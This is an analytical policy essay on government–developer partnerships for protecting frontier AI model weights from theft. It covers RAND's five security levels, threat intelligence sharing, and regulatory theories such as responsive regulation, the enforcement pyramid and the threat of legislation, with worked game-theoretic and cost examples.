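# Responsive regulation, co-regulation and the threat of legislation in frontier AI security

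## What security partnerships protect and how they can be governed

In a security partnership, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer and a government agree to work together to protect the developer's models from theft, though no law requires them to. The developers concerned, known as frontier developers, are the few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose models. They most need to protect a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Governments care about the weights because someone who had them could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons work, and the public would bear most of the harm.

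### Why a stolen model stays stolen

Training a model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until its answers are good. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model means passing a user's input through them. A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

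A developer that keeps its weights to itself can act against misuse because it controls the computers the model runs on. It can monitor what users ask, ban accounts, tighten filters or switch the model off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found users whose work with its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development, banned them and strengthened its safeguards. A developer has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's machines. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless", since users can bypass them. Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same, and can pass the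 file on. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

The value of a stolen model depends on who steals it. *After Mythos*, a policy playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that China's AI ecosystem is roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. On that estimate, a stolen model would save a Chinese developer less than a year. A criminal group that could never train such a model would gain far more relative to what it had before.

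Rivals can also take a model's abilities without touching its weights. In distillation, they send a model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were doing this systematically (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The warning covered six firms and four families of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Developers need to limit queries and monitor accounts to counter distillation, because guarding the weights does little to stop it. Know-how is harder still to contain, because an engineer can give some of it away in a short conversation. Weights are easier to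 defend because they take up terabytes and a developer can keep them in a few places.

### Who might steal weights, and RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers judged that eight others are probably feasible only for the leading state services and groups of similar skill. The experts disagreed a good deal about what top states can do but broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

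Two recent American cases partly support them. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes the January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and the arrest in October of an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Both cases show that insiders are a threat too, although they involved documents and conversations rather than model weights.

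RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur and untargeted attempts | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat program |
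| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defense |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At the higher levels, for example, hardware limits the rate of outgoing data. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to leave the building, which gives guards time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and bound to hamper legitimate use.

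RAND offered the levels as a way to calibrate effort, not as a compliance standard, and said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Two later RAND reports, both from 2026, build on the scale without replacing it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds five parallel levels for know-how and lists 44 ways of stealing it. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for SL5 facilities for running trained models. That design still has to be turned into a working facility, and parts of SL5, such as building sites and buying hardware, have to begin years ahead.

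Attackers' capabilities have changed too. In 2025 Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 work, warned that AI models would increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). By 2026 *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reported that frontier systems could carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own. RAND's feasibility estimates described the attackers of 2024. A criminal gang with a capable model may now manage attacks that the experts then thought only states could carry out, and in that case SL3 measures no longer provide the protection listed in the table. One newsletter essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. This is a commentator's estimate, not an audit, but if it is about right, the companies are not yet ready to defend against the states that most worry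 their governments.

### What each side brings

Governments know things about attackers that companies cannot find out for themselves. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, divides this threat intelligence by its use. Strategic intelligence helps executives judge whether a foreign state is after their models, and therefore how much to spend on defense. Operational intelligence describes a particular campaign and its methods, as the September warning about distillation did. Tactical intelligence consists of details such as the internet addresses or malware an attacker is using today. One industry interviewee complained that the government sends too much tactical intelligence, which companies can often get on their own, and too little that would help executives make decisions.

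The exchange works best as a loop. In an example from Mitch and colleagues, intelligence officers learn of a phishing campaign against AI companies and write a "tearline", a declassified extract that leaves out how they found out. A lead agency passes it to the companies' security teams, who search their own systems and report back, even if they find nothing. The agency removes names and sends the combined result to the intelligence officers, who can then tell the affected companies more. Security clearances for company staff would allow fuller briefings, but the people briefed could share little with colleagues and would need access to secure rooms.

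Governments can also test AI companies' defenses and help vet their staff. NSA, CISA and the armed services have teams that imitate foreign attackers and can draw on classified knowledge of how those attackers work. Federal agencies already screen some private employees, such as transportation workers, and could help AI companies check the people who handle model weights. Government help may matter most at the highest security level, SL5, which RAND thought would probably take assistance from the national security community to reach in full. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that leading companies are also asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, a protection from liability that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation.

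In return, developers can give government testers access to their systems and explain how they store and run the weights, since agencies may lack expertise in this. They can also report incidents, including failed attempts. Officials do not run the industry, so without these reports they would know little about attacks on it. But more sharing is not always better. Mitch and colleagues point to federal information-sharing platforms that companies hardly used, and warn that a security team with more reports than it can read may miss an important one.

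The main American arrangements are a patchwork:

- NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, offers defense contractors threat intelligence and penetration tests (attempts to break in, with the owner's consent), and IAPS wants it to extend that model to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights.
- CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative collects voluntary reports of incidents, removes identifying details and passes the lessons to other companies.
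- The Frontier Model Forum lets member companies share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other.
- The SL5 Task Force, which Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes, brings together more than 50 participants from AI companies, national security, data centers and chip suppliers to write a technical standard for SL5.
- The White House was working with companies on secret safety measures by August 2026, according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, and six technology companies signed its voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September.

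### From self-regulation to direct regulation

These arrangements leave most decisions to the developer. Scholars of regulation have long asked how much a government should take over. The political scientists Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe a continuum in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008). At one end, officials only help private rule-makers. Further along, they approve the private rules or lend them public authority, and at the far end they impose rules and punish those who break them. Four points on that continuum matter for model weights.

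- In self-regulation, firms write and enforce their own rules. A developer might publish a policy that promises stronger protection for its weights once a model passes some threshold of capability, and decide for itself when that has happened.
- In co-regulation, public authorities and firms share the work of writing or enforcing rules, with law behind them. The European Union's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can meet a security duty in the AI Act, is the nearest example.
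- In meta-regulation, the state regulates how firms regulate themselves. A law might require each frontier developer to write a plan for protecting its weights, and have a regulator check the plan and whether the developer follows it. What Héritier and Lehmkuhl call regulated self-regulation, private rule-making inside a framework set by legislation, comes close to this.
- In direct regulation, the state sets the requirements and penalizes breaches. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes this for the United States, with government hazard levels, matching safeguards for each level and independent examiners inside the companies.

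Real designs mix these approaches. In the strictest scheme in Mitch and colleagues, Congress would create a new institute in the Department of Commerce with power to inspect developers, attempt break-ins, levy fines and suspend operations. Each developer would still submit its own security plan. They also describe two voluntary schemes. In one, the government would authorize a developer's models for federal use only if the developer met security standards. In the other, an industry consortium would certify its members and could publicly withdraw the certificate.

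They expect the government-enforced scheme to provide the most security and to burden industry the most. They expect self-regulation with voluntary government help to provide the least security and impose almost no burden. Most security partnerships now fall into this category. These are judgments based on security rules in other American industries and 17 interviews in early 2025. Nobody had tried any of the schemes on AI developers.

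### When security becomes costly

A developer has commercial reasons to protect its weights, and the less demanding measures in RAND's table would make sense for almost any company with secrets. The more demanding ones are harder to justify. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this neither feasible nor justified. At SL5, a company would have to bar engineers from plugging in outside devices, even to fix a critical fault in a running product. A competitor that skips such measures can release its models sooner. Mitch and colleagues add that a developer may lose its incentive to invest in security if it believes its peers are not investing.

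A partnership does not remove that pressure. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can keep receiving the government's briefings while it postpones building the isolated network, and nothing obliges it to continue when security becomes costly.

There are four main views on how to govern security partnerships. Advocates of responsive regulation want government to begin with persuasion and keep penalties or legislation in reserve for developers that stop cooperating. Supporters of co-regulation want the law to set the duty and industry to help write the detailed rules. Others hold that a partnership can last without any mandate. A fourth group wants binding security duties from the start.

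## The view that regulators should begin with persuasion and keep penalties in reserve

Responsive regulation grew out of a long-running dispute about how to make companies obey the law. One side held that companies comply only when they fear punishment, and the other that inspectors achieve more by advising and persuading. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that each side was right about some companies some of the time. They advised regulators to begin with persuasion, penalise a firm that exploits it, and return to persuasion once the firm reforms.

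John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work, especially in nursing homes. He met managers who made expensive changes because the law required them, even where regulators never prosecuted anyone. Others took advantage of any inspector who trusted them, and some did both at different times. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that roughly 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as they believed the government would punish the 5 percent. These figures were only his impression, but they illustrate why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted both persuasion and penalties.

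Starting with penalties has drawbacks. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes at every opportunity spends more time in court than inspecting mines. Managers who meant to comply resent being treated as cheats, and some start looking for loopholes. The regulator then closes these with more specific rules, which become outdated when technology changes quickly, as it does in AI security.

### The enforcement pyramid

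Ayres and Braithwaite drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base, because most enforcement should happen there. In their example, the layers above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the firm's license and, at the tip, permanent loss of the license. The regulator moves up a layer when the firm refuses to cooperate and back down when it complies.

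The severe sanctions at the top are supposed to make persuasion at the base work, in different ways for different firms. A calculating firm weighs the cost of fixing a problem now against all the sanctions that may follow if it refuses. A firm that wants to obey the law gets some assurance that competitors who cheat will be punished. The regulator should hardly mention its powers to firms of this second kind. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who considers cheating, thinks of trouble with the tax office and drops the idea without calculating anything. If an auditor later finds an honest mistake in his return and opens by accusing him of fraud, he resists. They called the kind of regulator they had in mind a "benign big gun", meaning one that is polite in daily business but known to be able to impose severe sanctions.

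The evidence Ayres and Braithwaite had for this view was suggestive at best. In an earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague had found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used. The central bank could take over other banks, for instance, and the broadcasting tribunal could revoke a station's license. The data could not show whether these agencies got better results than others. Ayres and Braithwaite also relied on psychological experiments in which heavy-handed rewards and punishments weakened people's own motivation to behave well. Much of that work was on children and students, whose choices are very different from a company's decision about whether to isolate its servers.

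Their better argument for the middle layers is that a regulator with smaller sanctions can respond to a small breach and keep heavier ones in reserve for a larger breach. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a station off the air, it will not do so over an ordinary breach, because the public would think the punishment absurd. The station knows this, so the threat has no effect. An agency whose only power was to shut down a developer's main product would be in the same position if the developer postponed a review of who can copy its model weights. The middle layers also discourage delay. Without them, a firm gains by prolonging negotiations, since every month of talks puts off the cost of complying.

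Ayres and Braithwaite added a second pyramid for whole industries. Government first leaves an industry to regulate itself. If that fails, it can require each firm to write its own rules, which the government then approves and enforces. The next step is government rules with penalties at the regulator's discretion, and the last is government rules with automatic penalties. The prospect of moving up this pyramid gives an industry association a reason to discipline members whose behavior might bring stricter regulation on everyone.

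### The game behind the pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite took part of their theory from Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), which modeled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses between flexible and strict enforcement. Each side gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates, but both do worse when both try this than when both cooperate.

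Scholz illustrated the problem with a polluting factory. Complying costs the factory $2 million a year if the regulator is flexible and lets it find its own way to cut emissions. Evading a flexible regulator costs $1 million. If the factory evades and the regulator is strict, legal battles raise the cost to $3 million. The factory pays the most, $4 million, if it develops its own solution in good faith and the regulator then insists on the official equipment as well. If the two dealt with each other only once, the factory would save money by evading, whether the regulator was flexible or strict. When they deal with each other repeatedly, the regulator can respond to what the factory did last time.

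An example with invented payoffs shows how much a developer must value the future to keep cooperating. Suppose that in each period the developer gets 3 if it and the regulator both cooperate, 5 if it evades while the regulator trusts it, and 1 if neither cooperates. It might evade by telling the regulator that only a few engineers can copy the model weights when hundreds can. Suppose also that the regulator always detects evasion and never cooperates again.

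The developer values next period's payoff at some fraction *w* of the same payoff today. This discount factor combines the developer's impatience with its estimate of the chance that there will be a next period at all. The two strategies are then worth:

- Always cooperate: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)
- Evade from the start: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Cooperation is at least as good as evasion when 3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. A developer that evades gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later period, so it will cooperate if it cares enough about later periods. With *w* at 0.8, cooperation yields 15 and evasion 9. With *w* at 0.3, cooperation yields about 4.3 and evasion about 5.4.

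A regulator can lower the threshold by punishing hostility more harshly or by making cooperation more rewarding. If a harsher top sanction cuts the payoff from hostility from 1 to −3, the developer cooperates at any *w* of 0.25 or more. Raising the payoff from cooperation from 3 to 4 has the same effect. Similarly, in Scholz's workplace safety example, letting cooperative firms use methods that were 10 percent cheaper lowered the threshold from 0.67 to 0.23, and sanctioning them more leniently lowered it to 0.24. Firms respond to the difference in treatment, so a fine that falls equally on cooperative and evasive firms does not encourage cooperation. Flexibility could be valuable in protecting model weights. For instance, a regulator could let a developer replace hardware limits on outgoing data with another measure that protected the weights equally well.

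The regulator in this example never forgives, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite wanted one that does. Scholz preferred tit for tat, in which the regulator cooperates at first and then copies whatever the firm did last. A developer can exploit this by evading, complying through one period of punishment, and evading again. If it gets 0 in the punishment periods, its payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which are worth 5 / (1 − *w*²). Cooperation is then the better choice only when *w* is at least two-thirds. A developer with a *w* of 0.6 would therefore cooperate with an unforgiving regulator but exploit a forgiving one. The pyramid partly solves this, because the regulator can forgive a firm and still start higher up the next time.

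All these thresholds depend on the regulator seeing every evasion, which is a generous assumption when the evasion is a badly guarded file.

### A pyramid for model weights

A pyramid for model weight security would begin with the help governments already give and end with an order to stop. The table compares its five levels with the powers that existed in October 2026.

| Rung | What the regulator does | United States | European Union |
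|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and joint testing | Briefs the developer on threats and tries to break in with its consent | Partly, by agreement: CISA shares lessons from incidents, and NSA tests defense contractors | Partly: the Code of Practice gives guidance, but the European Commission has no counterpart to NSA |
| Corrective plan | Agrees a dated plan for closing the gaps that the tests found | No general federal power to require one | Yes: the Commission can make a developer's commitments binding |
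| Publicity | Names a developer that has missed its deadlines | No formal procedure | No separate sanction |
| Fines | Charges more for longer or repeated failures | No federal fine for weak weight security; California can seek up to $1 million per violation of its own law | Yes: up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Suspension | Stops the developer from training or running the model until it fixes the problem | No power designed for this | Partly: the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market |

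The European powers come from the AI Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's security duty since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The state can fine a developer that does not follow its own framework.

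The American enforcement pyramid consists almost entirely of its base, persuasion. Federal officials can offer a developer a good deal of help, but they have little to escalate to if it puts off expensive security work. California's maximum fine is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. The strictest scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe would add most of the missing levels.

The EU has the opposite problem, with sanctions near the top of its enforcement pyramid but less to offer at the bottom, where developers would most want intelligence about foreign services' plans. Its top sanction, withdrawing a model from the European market, is also poorly suited to weight security because the weights stay on the same servers, where a thief can still reach them. To prevent theft, a suspension would have to cover the weights themselves, for example by requiring the developer to take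 them off any connected network until its defenses pass a test.

Publicity could be a strong rung, since Braithwaite's interviews with executives suggested that companies dread a damaged reputation even when they lose no sales. But a regulator that announces a weakness in a developer's security also tells thieves where to look. It could instead say that the developer had missed a deadline, and withhold the technical details until the developer had fixed the weakness.

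### Rewards for leaders and a third party at the table

Braithwaite later decided that the pyramid of sanctions was incomplete, and added a pyramid of supports in *Responsive Regulation*, an online overview that shares the book's title. Braithwaite argues that regulators should look for what firms do well and help them do more of it, so that the leading firms raise the industry's standard and then bring the laggards up to it. For model weights, the lower supports might be praise and security clearances, and the higher ones money or expert staff for the first developer willing to build an SL5 facility.

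Braithwaite does not think that supports can replace sanctions. *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002) argues that punishment is more useful than reward because firms are more likely to game rewards. A developer might put off a security measure it could afford in the hope that the government would pay for it. Braithwaite also qualifies the claim that tough sanctions at the top of the pyramid push regulation down to persuasion. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) warns that violence at the top can backfire, though this matters more for armed enforcement than for fining a software company.

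A cooperative approach also risks capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Cooperation grows most easily when the same officials deal repeatedly with a few companies in one industry, especially when the officials used to work there. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that these are also the best conditions for capture and corruption. Agencies can guard against both by rotating inspectors or giving them less discretion, but then they lose much of the cooperation. Weight security has nearly all of these conditions. It has a handful of developers and a small group of specialists, and there are few places outside the companies where officials could have learned the job.

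In Scholz's game, capture would lead the firm to evade every time, because an agency that gains enough political support from being lenient will go on cooperating whatever the firm does.

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was tripartism, which gives a public-interest group a role alongside the regulator and the firm. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. It could punish a cheating firm directly and put pressure on a regulator that let the firm off. Because the group might also be captured, they wanted rival groups to compete for the role and members to be able to vote out their representative. Their simplest example was workplace safety, where an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, reads the report and can take action if the inspector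 does nothing. Most Australian states had moved in this direction by the time Ayres and Braithwaite wrote.

Critics worried that the third party would become a shadow regulator, or that disputes over who represents the public would halt the process. For model weights, the right to information is the hardest of the three rights to grant, because a full account of a developer's defenses is also what a thief would most want.

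### Where escalation can go wrong

In *Really Responsive Regulation*, the British legal scholars Baldwin and Black (2008) accepted that the pyramid improved on the old debate over persuasion and punishment, but thought it left regulators considering too few factors. Besides whether a firm cooperates, they wanted regulators to respond to how the firm thinks and operates, the institutions around the regulator, how different regulatory tools interact, whether the regime is working, and changes in any of these. They had studied enforcement at the British environment department, where much of the difficulty was finding offenders. In sea fishing, inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, and nobody knew how many offenses they missed.

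One objection they discuss is especially serious for model weights. If a failure could be catastrophic, a regulator may not have time to climb the pyramid. Scholz saw an advantage of tit for tat in the fact that a persistent evader gets the better of the regulator only once, but a single theft of model weights may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A regulator can reduce this problem by escalating at signs of weak defenses, such as a failed break-in test or a missed deadline, instead of waiting for a theft. For the most dangerous models, it could also start above persuasion. I do not think this abandons the theory, since Ayres and Braithwaite never claimed that one design suited every industry, but it does give up the presumption that persuasion comes first.

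Firms' mixed motives are another difficulty for this view. Baldwin and Black note that competition or the culture of an industry often influences a firm's behavior more than its regulator does. If most problems come from firms that ignore advice, a regulator wastes time by advising them first. Ayres and Braithwaite had argued that their strategy works whatever the mixture of motives, because the regulator appeals first to firms' sense of responsibility, then to their self-interest, and finally removes those that respond to neither. Braithwaite later partly agreed with the critics. He still wanted regulators to start by negotiating, but the next step would depend on the firm, with deterrence for calculating firms and loss of license for incompetent or irrational ones.

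Motives also differ inside a company, and the original theory deals with this well. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors take an inspector aside and explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair but would pay if the inspector insisted. A developer's head of security could use a regulator in the same way against colleagues who want to release a model sooner. This works only if the inspector is friendly enough for staff to confide in and has the power to change the company's decision.

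Regulators may also apply sanctions in the wrong order. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, observes that gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice. Baldwin and Black give several reasons. A regulator may lack the middle sanctions or the political backing to use them, or the legislature may have fixed the penalty in advance. When several agencies share the work, a firm may not know which to follow. An American developer could easily face one agency that asks it to report incidents in confidence and another that wants to impose penalties.

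Scholz noted that after a well-publicized catastrophe, an agency under pressure is likely to crack down on every firm, including those that had cooperated. If the first developer to report a theft were then the first to lose its license, others would learn not to report. The regulator could publish in advance which failures lead to which sanctions, and which are serious enough to skip the milder responses. Baldwin and Black accept that such guidelines help but warn that they can limit a regulator's discretion. They also cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung's complaint that a regulator that looks only at cooperation may be unfair, going easy on a friendly firm that has done great harm and coming down hard on a stubborn one over something minor. Guidelines would help reduce that unfairness, as would basing the regulator's first response on how dangerous the model is.

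Finally, a regulator may meet each firm too rarely for the repeated game to work. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that a purely profit-seeking firm will cheat if it expects only one encounter. Scholz cites 1,515 workplaces per federal safety inspector, compared with 63 sites per inspector in California's milk and dairy division, which had a reputation for being more cooperative. There are so few frontier developers that even a small office could assign several inspectors to each, so I doubt that meetings would be too rare.

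A regulator may need much longer to find out whether a developer has complied than the developer needs to comply. Scholz suggested treating a round of the game as the time a regulator needs to find out, and longer rounds lower the discount factor. He put the yearly factor for an average industrial company at about 0.8. If the regulator finds out only every two years, the factor falls to 0.64, which is too low for the forgiving regulator in the example above. At four years it is 0.41, which is too low even for the unforgiving regulator. Doubts about the regulator's future also lower the factor. A developer that gives the arrangement a 60 percent chance of lasting another year has a factor of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just under the unforgiving regulator's threshold of 0.5.

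A developer that thinks this year's releases will decide whether it survives may care even less about later rounds. Scholz expected the same of firms close to bankruptcy. The promise of a good relationship with the regulator will not sway such a company, but an immediate penalty might. In the example, evasion brings 2 more than cooperation in the first period, so a fine of more than 2 in that period would make evasion worse than cooperation, however little the developer cared about the future.

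## The view that voluntary agreements last only under a threat of legislation

American regulators can impose few penalties for weak protection of model weights, but developers may still cooperate because they expect Congress to pass a stricter law if they do not. Political scientists call this influence the shadow of hierarchy. Hierarchy is the state's power to impose decisions, and the shadow is the effect of that power on negotiations where the state does not use it.

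The threat that the state will legislate if voluntary cooperation fails is known as the "shadow of hierarchy". The concept comes from the German political scientists Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf, who wrote in the 1990s about governments and private groups making policy together. In *Governance with/out Government*, Börzel (2010) explains why voluntary cooperation might depend on this threat. Companies must spend time and money to cooperate, and unlike governments they have no duty to serve the public. They may accept an agreement that hurts them only if they fear that the state might otherwise impose something worse, and the same fear discourages them from breaking the agreement later. Industry associations cannot easily take the state's place, because they rarely have penalties strong enough to make their members comply.

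Héritier and Lehmkuhl add that a company's response depends on how likely it thinks legislators are to carry out the threat. Divisions inside a government make the threat less believable, as when the European Commission's environment department wanted legislation on recycling while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation.

### Signing, complying and making a difference

Supporters of this view often treat three claims as one: that companies need a threat to sign an agreement, that they need one to keep it, and that the agreement needs one to reduce harm. A developer could sign a security agreement but never build the isolated network it promised. Even if it kept every promise, its model weights could still be stolen because it had promised too little.

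The evidence that a threat of legislation matters is strongest for the decision to sign an agreement. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found that such a threat prompted the European plastics and paper industries to regulate themselves. Their findings on compliance are mixed. Once the industries had averted legislation, the government put little pressure on either, and the paper industry complied better because it had stronger commercial reasons to recycle. A company's own interest can therefore partly substitute for a threat of legislation.

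It is harder to establish whether a threat makes agreements reduce harm. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, cites studies which judged that many voluntary agreements would perform better under a real threat of other measures, but this is informed opinion rather than the result of a test. The case studies that Héritier and Lehmkuhl collected don't answer the question either, because they measured decisions and the first steps to carry them out, such as hiring staff, but not long-term effects.

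The theory is also hard to test. In a modern state, companies nearly always negotiate under some possibility of legislation, so researchers can rarely find an agreement with no threat behind it. If they credit every success to an unstated threat, no case could count against the theory. Researchers can learn more by comparing agreements made under stronger and weaker threats.

The theory may also apply to some kinds of cooperation more than others. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *Self-Regulation by Associations*, ask whether companies need a threat only when an agreement redistributes costs and benefits. If so, developers might keep sharing warnings about attackers without a threat, since all of them gain. They might still need one to isolate model weights, because the developer pays for that and much of the benefit goes to the public.

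### What a developer would pay to avoid a mandate

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while legislation remains possible. In the model, when there is a single company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off than waiting for the legislature. A higher chance of legislation generally leads to an agreement that cuts pollution more. If the chance is high enough, the agreement can reach the level of protection that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

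Suppose a security mandate would cost a developer $400 million a year, net of any benefit to the developer, and has a 25 percent chance of passing. The expected cost of doing nothing is then $100 million a year, so a risk-neutral developer, which cares only about the average cost, would accept voluntary measures costing up to that amount if they removed the risk of a mandate. If the chance were only 5 percent, it would accept no more than $20 million a year. A more cautious developer would pay more to remove the risk.

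The government also compares the agreement with waiting for Congress. Suppose the mandate would give the public protection worth $600 million a year, and each dollar of voluntary measures buys $2 of protection because the developer can choose the cheapest methods. If the mandate has a 25 percent chance of passing, waiting is worth $150 million to a government that cares only about protection, so it should accept no less than $75 million of voluntary measures. The two sides can then settle anywhere between $75 million and $100 million.

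The developer's own interest in security raises its limit. If the measures would also save it $60 million a year, for example by protecting its trade secrets, it will accept them whenever:

cost of the measures − its own benefit ≤ chance of a mandate × cost of the mandate

| Chance of a mandate | Least the government should accept | Most the developer will accept | Most it will accept with a $60 million benefit of its own |
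|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $60 million |
| 5% | $15 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| 25% | $75 million | $100 million | $160 million |
| 50% | $150 million | $200 million | $260 million |

No threat is needed for measures that save the developer more than they cost, as many at RAND's lower security levels probably do. For a package that costs $150 million and saves the developer $60 million, the threat is enough only if the chance of a mandate is at least 22.5 percent.

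These figures hold only if signing removes the risk completely. If Congress would still have a 10 percent chance of passing the mandate, signing reduces the risk by only 15 percentage points, which is worth $60 million to the developer instead of $100 million. An agreement that satisfies both parties may also be bad for everyone else. In *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, Hansen (1997) warned that some agreements could raise companies' costs and leave society worse off.

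Companies sometimes act before anyone negotiates with them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that companies can restrain themselves just enough that the public does not bother to campaign for a law. Suppose a law would be worth $150 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $50 million. The public would gain nothing by campaigning if it already had voluntary measures worth $100 million to it. If the campaign would cost $120 million, measures worth $30 million would be enough. Companies can therefore offer least where the public finds it hardest to organize, which may be the case for the theft of model weights, a technical subject that few voters follow.

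Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released less toxic pollution when membership of conservation groups rose. They took rising membership as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. The theory needs comparisons like this, but people who join conservation groups may also complain to companies directly or buy from someone else, which could explain the result.

A developer can also lower the chance of legislation by lobbying. If $10 million of lobbying cut the chance from 25 to 15 percent, it would save the developer an expected $40 million and reduce the most it would spend on security from $100 million to $60 million. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models environmental and polluter lobbies competing to influence the legislature, and still finds that a beneficial agreement emerges. *Non-binding voluntary agreements* (2007), which also deals with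 enforcement, however, recommends using such agreements only selectively, depending on the industry and lobbyists' influence over Congress.

### Why compliance may fade

A threat of legislation that persuades a developer to sign a voluntary agreement may be gone by the time the developer has to spend money to comply. Legislators who think the agreement has solved the problem turn to other issues, and the developer then has less to fear from breaking its promises.

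Suppose the developer signed up to the $150 million package when the chance of a mandate was 25 percent. After its own benefit of $60 million, the package cost it $90 million a year, less than the $100 million it expected to lose by refusing. Two years later, Congress has turned to other issues, and breaking the agreement would create only a 5 percent chance of a mandate. Stopping would now save the developer $90 million against an expected loss of $20 million, so it stops, even if the danger of theft hasn't changed.

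This prediction depends on how quickly the threat would return if the developer broke its promises. If everyone noticed at once and Congress were as ready to act as before, the developer would still risk $100 million and would keep complying. But poor security is easy to hide. If there were only a 40 percent chance of anyone noticing, the developer's expected loss would fall to $40 million, and it would save money by stopping.

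Support for legislation may also be slow to recover. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments on environmental rules with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. If people respond similarly to AI security, an accord signed by every leading developer could reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate, even if it required little of them.

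Some measures should outlast the threat because the developer has already paid for them. Suppose $80 million of the yearly $150 million is the unrecoverable cost of a secure building. Stopping would then save only $70 million and lose the $60 million benefit, a net gain of $10 million. That is less than the $20 million the developer would risk even with Congress distracted, so it would continue. Measures that keep burdening the developer, such as access limits that slow engineers down or security reviews that delay a release, are more likely to lapse.

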